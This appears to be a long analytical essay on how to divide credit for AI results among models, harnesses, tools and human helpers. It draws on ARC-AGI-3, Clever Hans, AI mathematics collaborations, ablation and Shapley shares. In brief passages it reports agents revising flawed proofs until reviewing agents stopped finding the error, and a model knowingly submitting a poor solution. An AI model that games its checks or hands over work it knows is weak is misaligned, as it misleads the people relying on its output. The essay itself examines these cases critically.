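| Web search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Manuals for the public games | No | Only for those games | Yes | No |
| Recorded human moves | No | Only for those games | No | No |

Requiring parts to be general purpose excludes the Foundation's replay program. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outside developers post their systems, has the same requirement for entry. But a general-purpose part can do a very specific job. A web search might find a full solution to a public game, as it might have found the official fixes in Fan and colleagues' repair tasks.

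Availability is the test closest to the one Clark and Chalmers use. They count the notebook partly because Otto always has it with him. The test suits a customer who wants to know what a product will do, but it is a strange test of the model. If OpenAI withdrew retained reasoning, the setting would fail the test even though Astra's network had not changed.

Whether a part belongs to the model depends mostly on whether the model operates it. This test includes the interpreter and excludes AVO's supervisor, which can redirect the agent without the agent calling it. Applied strictly, the test also excludes retained reasoning, because software stores the reasoning whether or not the model requests it. That seems too strict, since people don't decide to store most of their memories either.

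For ARC-AGI-3, freedom from task knowledge is the hardest condition to give up, because the benchmark is about working out unfamiliar games. It needs a qualification, however. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In TU93, a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. These programs are full of task knowledge, but the system gained it by playing. The test should exclude only knowledge that came from outside. (ARC Prize still reports such results as the joint work of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no interpreter or scratch pad.)

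Outside knowledge can also enter through training, which rules about harnesses don't cover. The Decoder's report on Opus 5's score notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it for similar puzzles. There is no evidence that the model was trained on the test games. But a score earned without a custom harness can still reflect preparation, and the Foundation's paper also treats training on lookalike games as overfitting.

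The adapter gave the system no information about the games, so by the test of task knowledge, Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that a system consisting of Astra, retained reasoning and compaction can work out new games of this kind. The 62.7% is evidence of how well Astra does when it retains only the notes it selects. Adams and Aizawa could accept both statements and would object only to the further claim that the stored reasoning was part of Astra.

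## Who gets the credit when people guide, select or check the work

In most real work, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, people help while the system is running. The user of the repair agent describes the fault and approves the patch. These people are part of the system by definition, so their help can't show that the system failed to do X. It can show that the *software* (the model with its harness, tools and memory) didn't do X by itself, which is a matter of ownership. It can also refute a fourth kind of claim, about *autonomy*, which is that the software got from the request to the result without anyone stepping in.

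People can contribute to a result in at least five ways. None of them counts against the existence claim if the claim includes the people. They differ on the other two:

| What people do | Against the software's ownership? | Against autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Give feedback during training | No | No |
| Choose the problem | No, unless the choice gives away the method | Only if the claim includes finding problems |
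| Give hints during the work | Yes, for the steps they hint at | Yes |
| Select among outputs | Yes for the success rate, no for the chosen output | Yes |
| Check the final result | No | Only if the claim includes knowing that the result is right |

### Teaching and setting the task

Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then adjust the network to produce more of the kind they prefer. This help ends before the user makes a request. Similarly, a driving instructor who gave lessons months ago isn't driving the car during the test, unless they use the second brake pedal. The difference is whether someone has to help again next time. Training feedback can still narrow a capability claim if it taught the model the answer to a question later used to test it.

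Choosing the problem is a larger contribution than it may look. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that a team asked Aletheia, a mathematical agent from Google DeepMind, to calculate quantities called eigenweights, and credits Aletheia with doing the whole research process independently, from understanding the problem to the final calculations. That can be true of everything after the team set the task. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) holds that the core of research is recognising which questions matter, and on that view the team did an important part of the research. But mathematicians often solve problems that other people posed, and they still get credit for the solutions.

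### Clever Hans and the Turk

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Von Osten sincerely believed in the horse's ability. Hans also answered correctly for other people when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a secret signal between horse and owner.

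In experiments published in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst first varied what the questioners knew. Von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have known the answer. He got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated the tests knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31 right. Pfungst also used large blinkers to vary what Hans could see. When Hans couldn't see the questioner, he usually failed, although he could still hear the question.

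Together these experiments showed that the answer came from the questioner and that it reached Hans by sight. Pfungst then found that Hans started tapping when people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could get Hans to tap any number by making these movements on purpose.

This refuted the claim that Hans could add. It didn't refute the claim that Hans and a visible questioner who knew the answer could together tap out correct sums, which the 29 right answers support. That claim is merely dull, because the questioner could do the sum without a horse. (Hans did have one remarkable ability of his own, which was to notice movements that people didn't know they were making.)

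Users of a chatbot can do what von Osten did. If a teacher who knows the answer to a question replies "Are you sure?" whenever the chatbot gets it wrong and "Thanks" when it gets it right, the conversation will tend to end on the right answer. She could find out how much her doubts contributed by asking "Are you sure?" after every answer, or by having someone who doesn't know the answer ask the questions.

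The chess-playing Turk is the limiting case. Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed it in Vienna in 1770. It was a carved figure seated at a cabinet full of clockwork, and it beat most opponents because a strong chess player hid inside the cabinet and worked its arm. The cabinet and the man together did play chess, so the existence claim holds even here. But the man could have played just as well at an ordinary table, so the chess playing was never a system-level capability. Anyone who found him would have understood the trick at once, whereas searching von Osten's yard would have revealed nothing, because the people helping Hans stood in plain view and didn't know they were helping.

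### Hints on unsolved problems

Mathematicians working with an AI on an open problem can supply part of the solution, though they can't give away the answer as von Osten did, because they don't have it. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system designed to work with mathematicians on such problems. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with the mathematician and passes tasks to other agents, some of which review the others' proofs.

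Marc Lackenby used it on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. One can specify a group by a list of relations that its elements must satisfy. The question was whether every finite group has a finite list from which deleting any relation would make the group infinite. The system produced a proof that the answer is yes, but one of its reviewing agents found a flaw. Lackenby thought the proof's strategy was very clever, and when he read the reviewer's criticism, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, and he generalised the result and added examples.

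The software didn't solve the problem by itself, and neither did Lackenby, since the strategy came from the agents. It is less clear whether the software could have solved it without him. Zheng and colleagues don't report a run in which someone replied with an instruction that contained no mathematics, such as "try to repair this", and they don't compare the result with what Lackenby could have done given only the problem. Either comparison would be better evidence of his contribution than the story is.

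In two other cases the help came earlier. Bérczi gave the system a note with background on several conjectures and directions suggested by his experiments with another AI system. The system produced proofs of two conjectures, which people were still reviewing in detail when the paper came out. Rezchikov supplied papers relevant to a technical question. The system found a lemma that essentially answered the question, and the proof held up under careful checking. He seems to have contributed less of the argument than Lackenby did, though choosing the right papers can greatly narrow a search.

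The same system also has a mode that allows no human help after the question is asked. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested this mode on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. Epoch's staff entered the problems, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, against 19% for the Gemini model it was built on. (Epoch corrected the problem set the following month, so these scores aren't comparable with newer ones.) The system could therefore solve hard problems without hints, although it used more computation than the model alone. This doesn't show that it could have repaired Lackenby's proof, because giving a correct final answer is a different task from fixing a promising but failed attempt.

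### Picking one output in ten

A person can also greatly improve results without contributing any ideas. Suppose a repair agent produces a good patch one time in ten, and a programmer can always recognise a good one. If she picks the best of ten independent attempts instead of taking the first, her chance of getting a good patch rises from 10% to about 65%, by the same arithmetic as for the repeated proposals in Kambhampati's loop. With twenty attempts, it rises to about 88%.

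The agent gets credit for the patch she chose, because it wrote every line, but not for the 65% success rate. If she chose at random from the ten, the rate would drop back to 10%, because all of the improvement depends on her ability to tell good patches from bad ones. If a set of tests could tell them apart just as well, the software could select the patch itself and would get credit for the higher rate.

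Her judgement also has to be very good. Suppose she checks the ten patches in order and stops at the first one she accepts, but she accepts 90% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. Bad patches are nine times as common, so a patch she accepts is as likely to be bad as good. She ends up with a good patch about 43% of the time, a bad one about 43% of the time, and no patch the rest of the time.

Frequent selection can amount to authorship. If someone wrote a sonnet by repeatedly choosing the next letter from all 26 offered by a machine, she would be its author. Choosing one finished patch from ten is much closer to editing. Reports that mention "human selection" should include how many options there were and how often someone chose.

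Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can also hide selection by submitting many AI-written papers to conferences and announcing only the acceptances. This is especially tempting because conference reviewing is erratic. They cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The examples from Google's system have a milder form of the same problem. Zheng and colleagues say openly that other mathematicians found the system less useful, so we can't work out a success rate from the three successes.

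Checking a finished result is different if the check only produces a verdict. If a rejection leads to another attempt, the check is a form of selection, and if the checker explains what is wrong, the explanation is a hint. A final check may still matter a lot to the user. In Google's system, agents that couldn't repair an argument sometimes revised it until the reviewing agents could no longer find the error. Someone who relies on such a proof needs a person or an exact checker to determine whether it is correct.

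### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), the models worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists chose the subject. They asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), citing Anthropic's preprint, reports that 949 agent sessions worked for 21.5 hours without human intervention.

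Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for a closer look. An agent noticed that one of these genes was beside a row of short repeated DNA sequences like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

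If this account is complete, the agents did the searching and selecting, and people did little beyond setting the task and testing the result. That would support a strong claim of autonomy for the search, but a weaker one for the research as a whole, which also needed a laboratory.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, claimed that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian report based on The New York Times, says that he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude, and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models.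 Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations.

There are two disputes here, one about who found the system first and one about where the agents' result came from. If Mestre found the system first and Claude found it independently, he deserves credit for the earlier discovery, but Claude's agents still showed that they could make the discovery. If his drafts had entered the training data, the agents might have been looking for something a person had already described, and the case would be much more like Clever Hans. Mestre's earlier work supports his claim to priority, but by itself it isn't evidence that the drafts reached the model. Outsiders can't settle that without knowing what was in the training data.

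In an experiment from Anthropic's preprint, as Infobae describes it, the company gave seven of its models the DNA sequences directly, and the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When one of these models had the same data in files, along with analysis tools, it noticed them in only 32%, and in 39% of its attempts it never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. The experiment shows that these models can notice the pattern when someone gives them the right DNA, but not that they could have picked it out of the database without help. It also can't rule out the route that worried Mestre, because any drafts in the training data might have helped here too.

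A better test would be to use a model trained only on material from before Mestre's first upload. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests the same approach for mathematics, training a model on everything known up to some date and comparing its discoveries with what people found later.

### Research with hardly any help

Software can also work largely on its own and still fail. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, without hinting at promising approaches. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing credits. The papers' own authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

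The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened three times, all recorded by Kirgis and colleagues, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable rewrite. None of these interventions included guidance on how to answer the research questions, so the engineering was the agents' own work. The rewrite request makes it slightly less clear how much the agents contributed to the final prose.

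Both papers were bad, and the original authors scored one 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject"). The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

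This is nearly the reverse of Lackenby's case. He saw that a failed proof was worth saving, whereas these agents gave up on promising ideas and kept polishing poor ones. An hour of an experienced researcher's time might have made a large difference, but the experiment didn't test this because no run included such help. It also covered only two papers, and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that an AI had written them. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the first harness is less likely to have caused the failures.

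### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have begun to publish scales for how much of a result is the software's own work. When Google DeepMind presented Aletheia in early 2026, it proposed grading autonomy and significance separately. The autonomy grades run from mainly human work, through collaboration, to essentially autonomous work. It also proposed publishing a card with each result to record the important exchanges between people and the AI. Separate grades make sense because an AI can produce a trivial result fully autonomously. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote would score high on autonomy and low on significance.

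*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) has a scale for research in mathematics and machine learning. At its highest level, the AI is a "research associate" that plans in detail, runs experiments and writes a report. The researcher still brings the question or idea, steers the work, verifies the results and decides what is worth publishing. The amount of human help can vary within this level, so two projects could receive the same grade even if a person supplied the crucial step in one and only read the report in the other.

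People also disagree about what the highest level of such a scale should require. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* stated in April 2026 that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow domains where it searches a predetermined space. One of the paper's notions of autonomy requires the AI to make discoveries that it finds interesting and important. Aletheia's eigenweight calculation doesn't meet that standard, because a team assigned it, but it could still count as autonomous on a scale that measures only what happens after the assignment. Since then, according to Scripps News, OpenAI has announced a solution to a long-standing mathematical problem, after which mathematicians made claims similar to Mestre's.

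### Controls for human help

A log is more useful than a grade if it records every message, when it arrived, what the sender already knew and how many outputs people discarded. But even a perfect log shows only what people did. A transcript of von Osten's conversations with Hans would have shown no sign of help. To find out whether help mattered, researchers have to change it and see whether the results change.

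For a case like Lackenby's, one could save the state of the system just after the reviewing agent found the flaw and continue from there many times. In some runs a mathematician would offer a correction. In others the only reply would be "continue", which controls for the extra time and attempt. If both kinds of run succeeded equally often, the correction wasn't needed. Other mathematicians of similar experience would try the problem without the system, and some would also get the flawed proof. If those with the flawed proof did much better than those without it, the software's strategy was a contribution.

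When a person selects from a system's attempts, evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance and compare the person's choices with random ones. Helpers who don't know the answer are the best protection against unintended cues, as they were in Pfungst's experiments. They have to remain unaware of it throughout the run, because a helper who works out the answer halfway through can start giving it away without noticing.

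## Measuring how much each part contributes

Researchers can study the parts of the software in the same way as human help, by changing one thing and seeing how the results change. The most common method is *ablation*, which means removing or disabling one component and measuring how much performance falls. Fan and colleagues did this when they removed the planning routine from their repair agent. These losses often don't add up to the system's score, so they can't always be treated as each component's share of the credit.

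### Losses that add up to more than the score

Suppose researchers test a repair agent on a set of software faults. Given only a fault's description and the faulty file, the model correctly patches 20% of the faults. The harness alone repairs none. Together they repair 70%.

Removing the harness therefore lowers the agent's score by 50 points, and removing the model lowers it by 70, so the losses add up to 120 points from a score of 70. The agent needs both parts for 50 of its 70 points. Removing either part loses those 50 points, so adding the losses counts them twice.

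The 50 points are the *interaction effect*, the part of the result that appears only when the components work together. To calculate it, one takes the score of the combination, subtracts the score of each part alone, and adds back the score with neither part:

70 − 20 − 0 + 0 = 50

Losses can also add up to less than the score. Suppose the harness has two search tools, and either would find the faulty file. Removing one doesn't lower the score because the agent uses the other, so someone who removed them one at a time might conclude that the agent didn't need to search. The interaction effect between the tools is negative because each adds less when the other is present.

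A component's contribution may also depend on the model. Fan and colleagues' planning routine clearly helped their smallest model but not their largest, so its average effect across models would not be accurate for either one.

Even a large loss in performance after removing a component doesn't show that the component produces the capability. A radio goes silent without its fuse, but the fuse doesn't produce the sound. If an engineer deleted the few lines of Ark that read the model's messages, Ark would repair nothing, and this would show only that Ark needs those lines.

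Researchers also have to measure what the harness does alone, because it sometimes accomplishes something without a language model, as the script in the trade-records test did.

### Shapley shares

A standard method gives shares that do add up to 70. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group whose members achieve more together than apart. One adds the parts one at a time, notes how much each raises the score, and averages each part's increases over every possible order.

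Two parts can be added in two orders. If the model comes first, it adds 20 points and the harness then adds 50. If the harness comes first, it adds nothing and the model then adds 70. The model's share is 45, the average of 20 and 70, and the harness's share is 25, the average of 50 and 0.

For *n* parts, the share of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is any set of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the score the system gets with only those parts. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part *i*, and the second is what part *i* adds to the score when it is added to S.

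For the GPT-5.5 exam scores, the formula attributes 12.45 of the 15.8 points, or 79%, to tools. It replaces the earlier range with a single figure only by averaging the values from the two orders, and nothing else in OpenAI's results makes 79% the true answer.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares, and a part that never adds anything gets nothing. Also, if two sets of scores are added together, each part's share of the combined scores is the sum of its two separate shares. These conditions are sensible for dividing prize money, but they don't show that 45 points' worth of repairing happens in the model. If a safe opens only when two people turn their keys together, each key gets half the credit, even though turning one key alone does nothing to open the safe.

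With two parts, the rule gives each part its own score plus half of the interaction effect. Dividing the interaction in proportion to what each part can do alone would give the model all 70 points. A third option is to leave the interaction undivided and report 20 points for the model, none for the harness and 50 for the interaction. I find the third report the most informative, because readers can calculate the other two from it.

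The shares also depend on how we count the parts, even when the agent stays the same. Suppose the harness consists of a file reader and a patch applier, and having only one of them is no better than having neither. If we count them separately, the 50 points of interaction are divided three ways instead of two, so the model's share falls from 45 to about 36.7 and the harness's total rises from 25 to about 33.3. If we divided the same harness into nine pieces, all of them necessary, the model would get 25 and the harness 45.

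### Four modules and sixteen combinations

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley shares for an agent with four modules. One module plans, one reasons about the current situation, one chooses the next action, and one reflects on what went wrong. Each is a language model with its own instructions. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks, including online shopping, mathematics, formal proofs and operating a computer by typed commands.

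They couldn't simply remove a module, because the others rely on its output. They ran a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, in all four places and then replaced it with the model under test in every possible combination of places. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. (Ten would give 1,024, which is one reason such studies are rare.)

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much the shares vary with the task. The first two columns of figures are success rates in per cent, and the others are shares of the difference, in percentage points:

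| Task | Llama in all four | Claude in all four | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18.0 | 83.4 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Formal proofs | 5.5 | 85.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Operating a computer | 1.0 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
| Online shopping | 26.3 | 32.4 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 |

Most of the gain came from having Claude choose the actions in mathematics and formal proofs, and from having Claude do the reasoning in the computer tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent learns much of what it needs for a computer task while doing it, so it has to reason about each new result, whereas every step of a formal proof must be exactly right.

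The small shares in the last column mean that reflection by Claude was hardly better than reflection by Llama. They don't show whether reflection itself is useful, because every version of the agent had a reflection module. All the shares likewise measure improvement over Llama3-8B, not over having no module. They also don't divide credit between model and harness, because the software connecting the modules never changed.

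Yang and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline mattered by replacing Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo on a robot cooperation task. The shares changed, but they cared more about whether the tested models kept the same order. For reasoning, 91.67% of model pairs kept their order, compared with 86.11% for action and only 58.33% for reflection, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

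Yang and colleagues also found some support for the shares by having a separate AI model rate 2,180 steps from successful algebra runs. The ratings correlated with the shares at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action, so a module with a high share generally did its own job well.

The shares are less reliable as a guide to building an agent. Yang and colleagues used them to combine modules from different models, and report that combining modules with high shares consistently improves performance. In online shopping, the combination reached 43.31%, against 37.50% for the best single model. But in mathematics it reached 83.80%, below the 86.60% that Qwen2.5-32B reached when used for all four modules. A share is an average over combinations with Llama, so it doesn't necessarily predict how well Claude's plans work with another model's actions.

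### Three models and three harnesses

Researchers have to vary both the model and the harness to compare their effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for software repair in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. (This is not the Zhang group that built the trade-records test.) They argue that on long tasks, when the models are about equally capable, the harness often affects the score more than the model does.

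They ran three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the model's input and didn't retry failed tools. The improved one summarised old steps, described the tools more briefly and retried after temporary errors. The full one added a self-check at every step, detected repeated actions and could return the agent to an earlier state. Each combination had two runs, and the table gives the average percentage of tasks solved:

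| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these scores with *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. They find that the variance within each row, where only the harness changes, averages 18.48. This is 7.8 times the average variance within each column, where only the model changes (2.37).

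They also count ranking reversals. GPT-5.4 beats Kimi K2.6 with the minimal harness but loses to it with the improved one. With three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, nine such reversals were possible, and six occurred.

Both averages behind the ratio of 7.8 include the interaction between model and harness. One can also separate the interaction out. The choice of harness then accounts for 87.6% of the total variance in this table, the choice of model for 2.9% and the interaction for 9.5%, which makes the ratio of harness to model about 30.

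### How far the ratio can be trusted

Both ratios depend heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked these models because a public coding leaderboard scored them almost equally, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and they designed the harnesses to differ. If three equally good pianists each played a toy piano, an upright and a concert grand, nearly all the variance in how they sounded would come from the pianos, but we would learn little about how much pianists matter in general.

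Changing the selection of models and harnesses can reverse the result. Suppose Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower with every harness. The variance across harnesses would stay the same, but the variance between models would rise enough to lower the ratio from 7.8 to about 0.18. Keeping the real scores but dropping the minimal harness would lower it to about 3.3. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to models of comparable ability and say that 7.8 isn't a universal figure, so this is more a warning to people who quote the number than a refutation of the thesis.

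The gaps between the models could also be due to chance in which tasks were in the test. With any one harness, the best and worst models are between 2.5 and 5 points apart. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 4.5 points. That is roughly how much the gap would typically change with a different sample of similar tasks.

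Repeating the runs doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the repeats used the same 100 tasks. Each combination's two runs differed by at most one point, but runs aren't always so steady. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a study of 60,000 agent runs in which single runs varied enough to hide improvements of two or three points. Jarmak advises comparing systems task by task, which removes the differences in difficulty that affect both systems alike, but this requires scores for each task rather than two averages.

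The six reversals don't show that one harness really suits GPT-5.4 and another really suits Kimi K2.6. Six is the most that three harnesses allow, because two models can be ordered in only two ways, so at least two of the harnesses must agree on each pair. But if each harness had ordered the models at random, all six reversals would still occur 47% of the time. They are therefore what one would expect if the models were about equally good and chance decided their order.

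The benchmark is another problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. A model that remembers a fix may need less help from its harness.

The experiment still supports the more modest conclusion that every model did better with the full harness than with the minimal one. The improvement ranged from 8.5 to 13 points and appeared in both runs. If a leaderboard ran one of these models with the full harness and another with the minimal one, the model with the full harness would rank higher, whichever model it was.

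### Other comparisons of harnesses

Some public results show even larger effects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) introduced shared software for testing agents and reported 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks. According to Zhang and colleagues, its results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified show Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 68% with SWE-Agent, a harness designed for software work, and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. The same change lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12%.

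Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger set of 29,923 runs from the same leaderboard, covering 13 harnesses and 54 models, with each level of reasoning effort counted as a separate model. The models were not selected for being close in ability. When Hardy and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, they found a probability of about 50% that the model caused more of the variation in overall performance than the harness did.

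Harnesses did seem to matter more for which tasks an agent solved. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the harness than with the model. Two harnesses can therefore get the same average score by solving different tasks, and looking only at the averages would wrongly suggest that the harness made no difference.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how far one can trust a ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks. Rankings of the models inside them scored between 0.148 and 0.841. For models, they define reliability as

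M / (M + I/t + H/s + E/(ts))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. I is the variance that arises because different tasks are hard for different models, H is the variance that arises because different models work better with different harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. The test uses *t* tasks and *s* harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks I/t and E/(ts) but doesn't change H/s. If H is as large as M, the test's reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks it has. With four harnesses, the limit rises to 0.8.

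On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, for example, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates are uncertain, because most of the benchmarks had results for only two harnesses and many combinations of model and harness were missing. On one set of programming problems, only one of the 13 models had run with both harnesses.

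Other parts of the setup can matter as much as the harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It calls the choice of harness the biggest influence on overall performance, but later calls the company that hosts the model the biggest source of variation, especially for open models, which many companies host. Some hosts cut off long answers or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures. An analysis with only two factors, model and harness, would have to attribute these failures to one or the other.

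Epoch AI's own testing also illustrates why ablations change one thing at a time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, in February 2026 it upgraded the harness, the task environment, and the limits on how much text a model could use. Scores rose significantly, but because all three changed together, the rise doesn't show how much the harness contributed.

In one comparison, an elaborate harness brought no clear benefit. METR, a research organisation, measures an AI agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Critics wondered whether METR's own harnesses were holding models back, since AI companies had put so much work into commercial ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this. METR's ReAct harness is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.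 Its Triframe harness has the model propose several actions, rate them and carry out the best.

METR resampled its results many times to see how often each harness would come out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. To check whether too few tokens (the units in which models read and write text) were holding Claude Code back, METR gave it four times as many, but the preliminary result barely changed.

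This seems to conflict with the scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. The tasks were different, which may explain much of the conflict. METR also points out that companies build Claude Code and Codex for users who check in on the work, but its tests had no users. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more, although no one was there to reply.

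The comparisons also used different baseline harnesses. Claude Code's 9.5-point gain was measured against one particular harness on one set of tasks, much as Claude's share for reflection was measured against Llama. Replacing a harness that loses the agent's notes may bring a large gain, while replacing one good harness with another brings almost none. The evidence fits this explanation better than it fits a general rule that harnesses matter more than models.

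### Blame for failures

People who build agents usually want to know why a run failed, but blame is as hard to divide among the parts as credit. Qi and colleagues describe how, in a system of several agents, an invented fact or a message sent to the wrong agent can affect everything that follows. By the time the task fails, it may be hard to tell which agent made the decisive mistake, or when. They say that finding the mistake by hand is too slow for large systems, but that nobody knows what to improve without finding it.

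Suppose the shop's repair agent opens a long file and the tool returns only the first half. The model doesn't notice that the text stops mid-function, so it plans a change to the wrong file and writes a patch. The tests pass because none covers the last product on a page, and the user approves the patch. The user made the last mistake and the patch is the most visible one, but the shortened file may be the best place to start if we want to prevent the next failure.

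Jarmak recommends separating causes from symptoms with a counterfactual test of what would have happened if one step had gone differently. An engineer could restore the agent to the moment before it opened the file, give it the whole file and let it continue. One success wouldn't prove much, because the model's output varies. If 15 of 20 continuations succeeded with the whole file and 4 of 20 with half of it, the missing half mattered.

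Other changes might also have saved the run. A more careful model might have asked for the rest of the file, and a better test would have caught the bad patch. If any one of these changes would have been enough, the whole failure could be blamed on the lack of each one, and the blame would add up to more than 100%. A common approach is to blame the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. This helps an engineer decide where to begin, but it is a convention, like a Shapley share.

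METR's comparison of harnesses describes a failure by Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. The model made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may have a strong drive to tick items off a list and may dislike unticking them. But Claude Code's instructions tell the model to use to-do lists for long tasks, so the harness could equally be to blame. Running the same task many times with and without that instruction would show whether the list contributed. If the model knowingly submitted poor solutions only when it had a list, the failure would be an interaction effect, which neither the model nor the harness would have caused alone.

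Some recorded failures come from the scoring program rather than the agent. When METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial harnesses had done unusually badly, it found correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because they contained spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. An automatic method that attributes every failure to a component of the agent would have blamed the model or the harness for these correct answers.

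## Testing whether the whole does more than its parts

A model and a harness can together repair far more software faults than the two repair separately, in which case the combination clearly does something that neither part does. Teams of agents are harder to judge because each agent can sometimes complete the whole task alone. Five agents will usually solve more tasks than one even if they never communicate, so a higher score doesn't show that they worked together.

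### Heaps and circuits

In *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher William Wimsatt starts from the opposite case, a whole that really is nothing more than the sum of its parts. A property of such a whole is *aggregative*, and it has to meet four conditions:

- Rearranging the parts, or swapping one for a similar part from elsewhere, leaves the property unchanged.
- Adding or removing parts changes how much of the property there is, but not what kind of property it is.
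- Dividing the whole into different groups of parts and putting them back together leaves the property unchanged.
- The parts neither help nor hinder one another.

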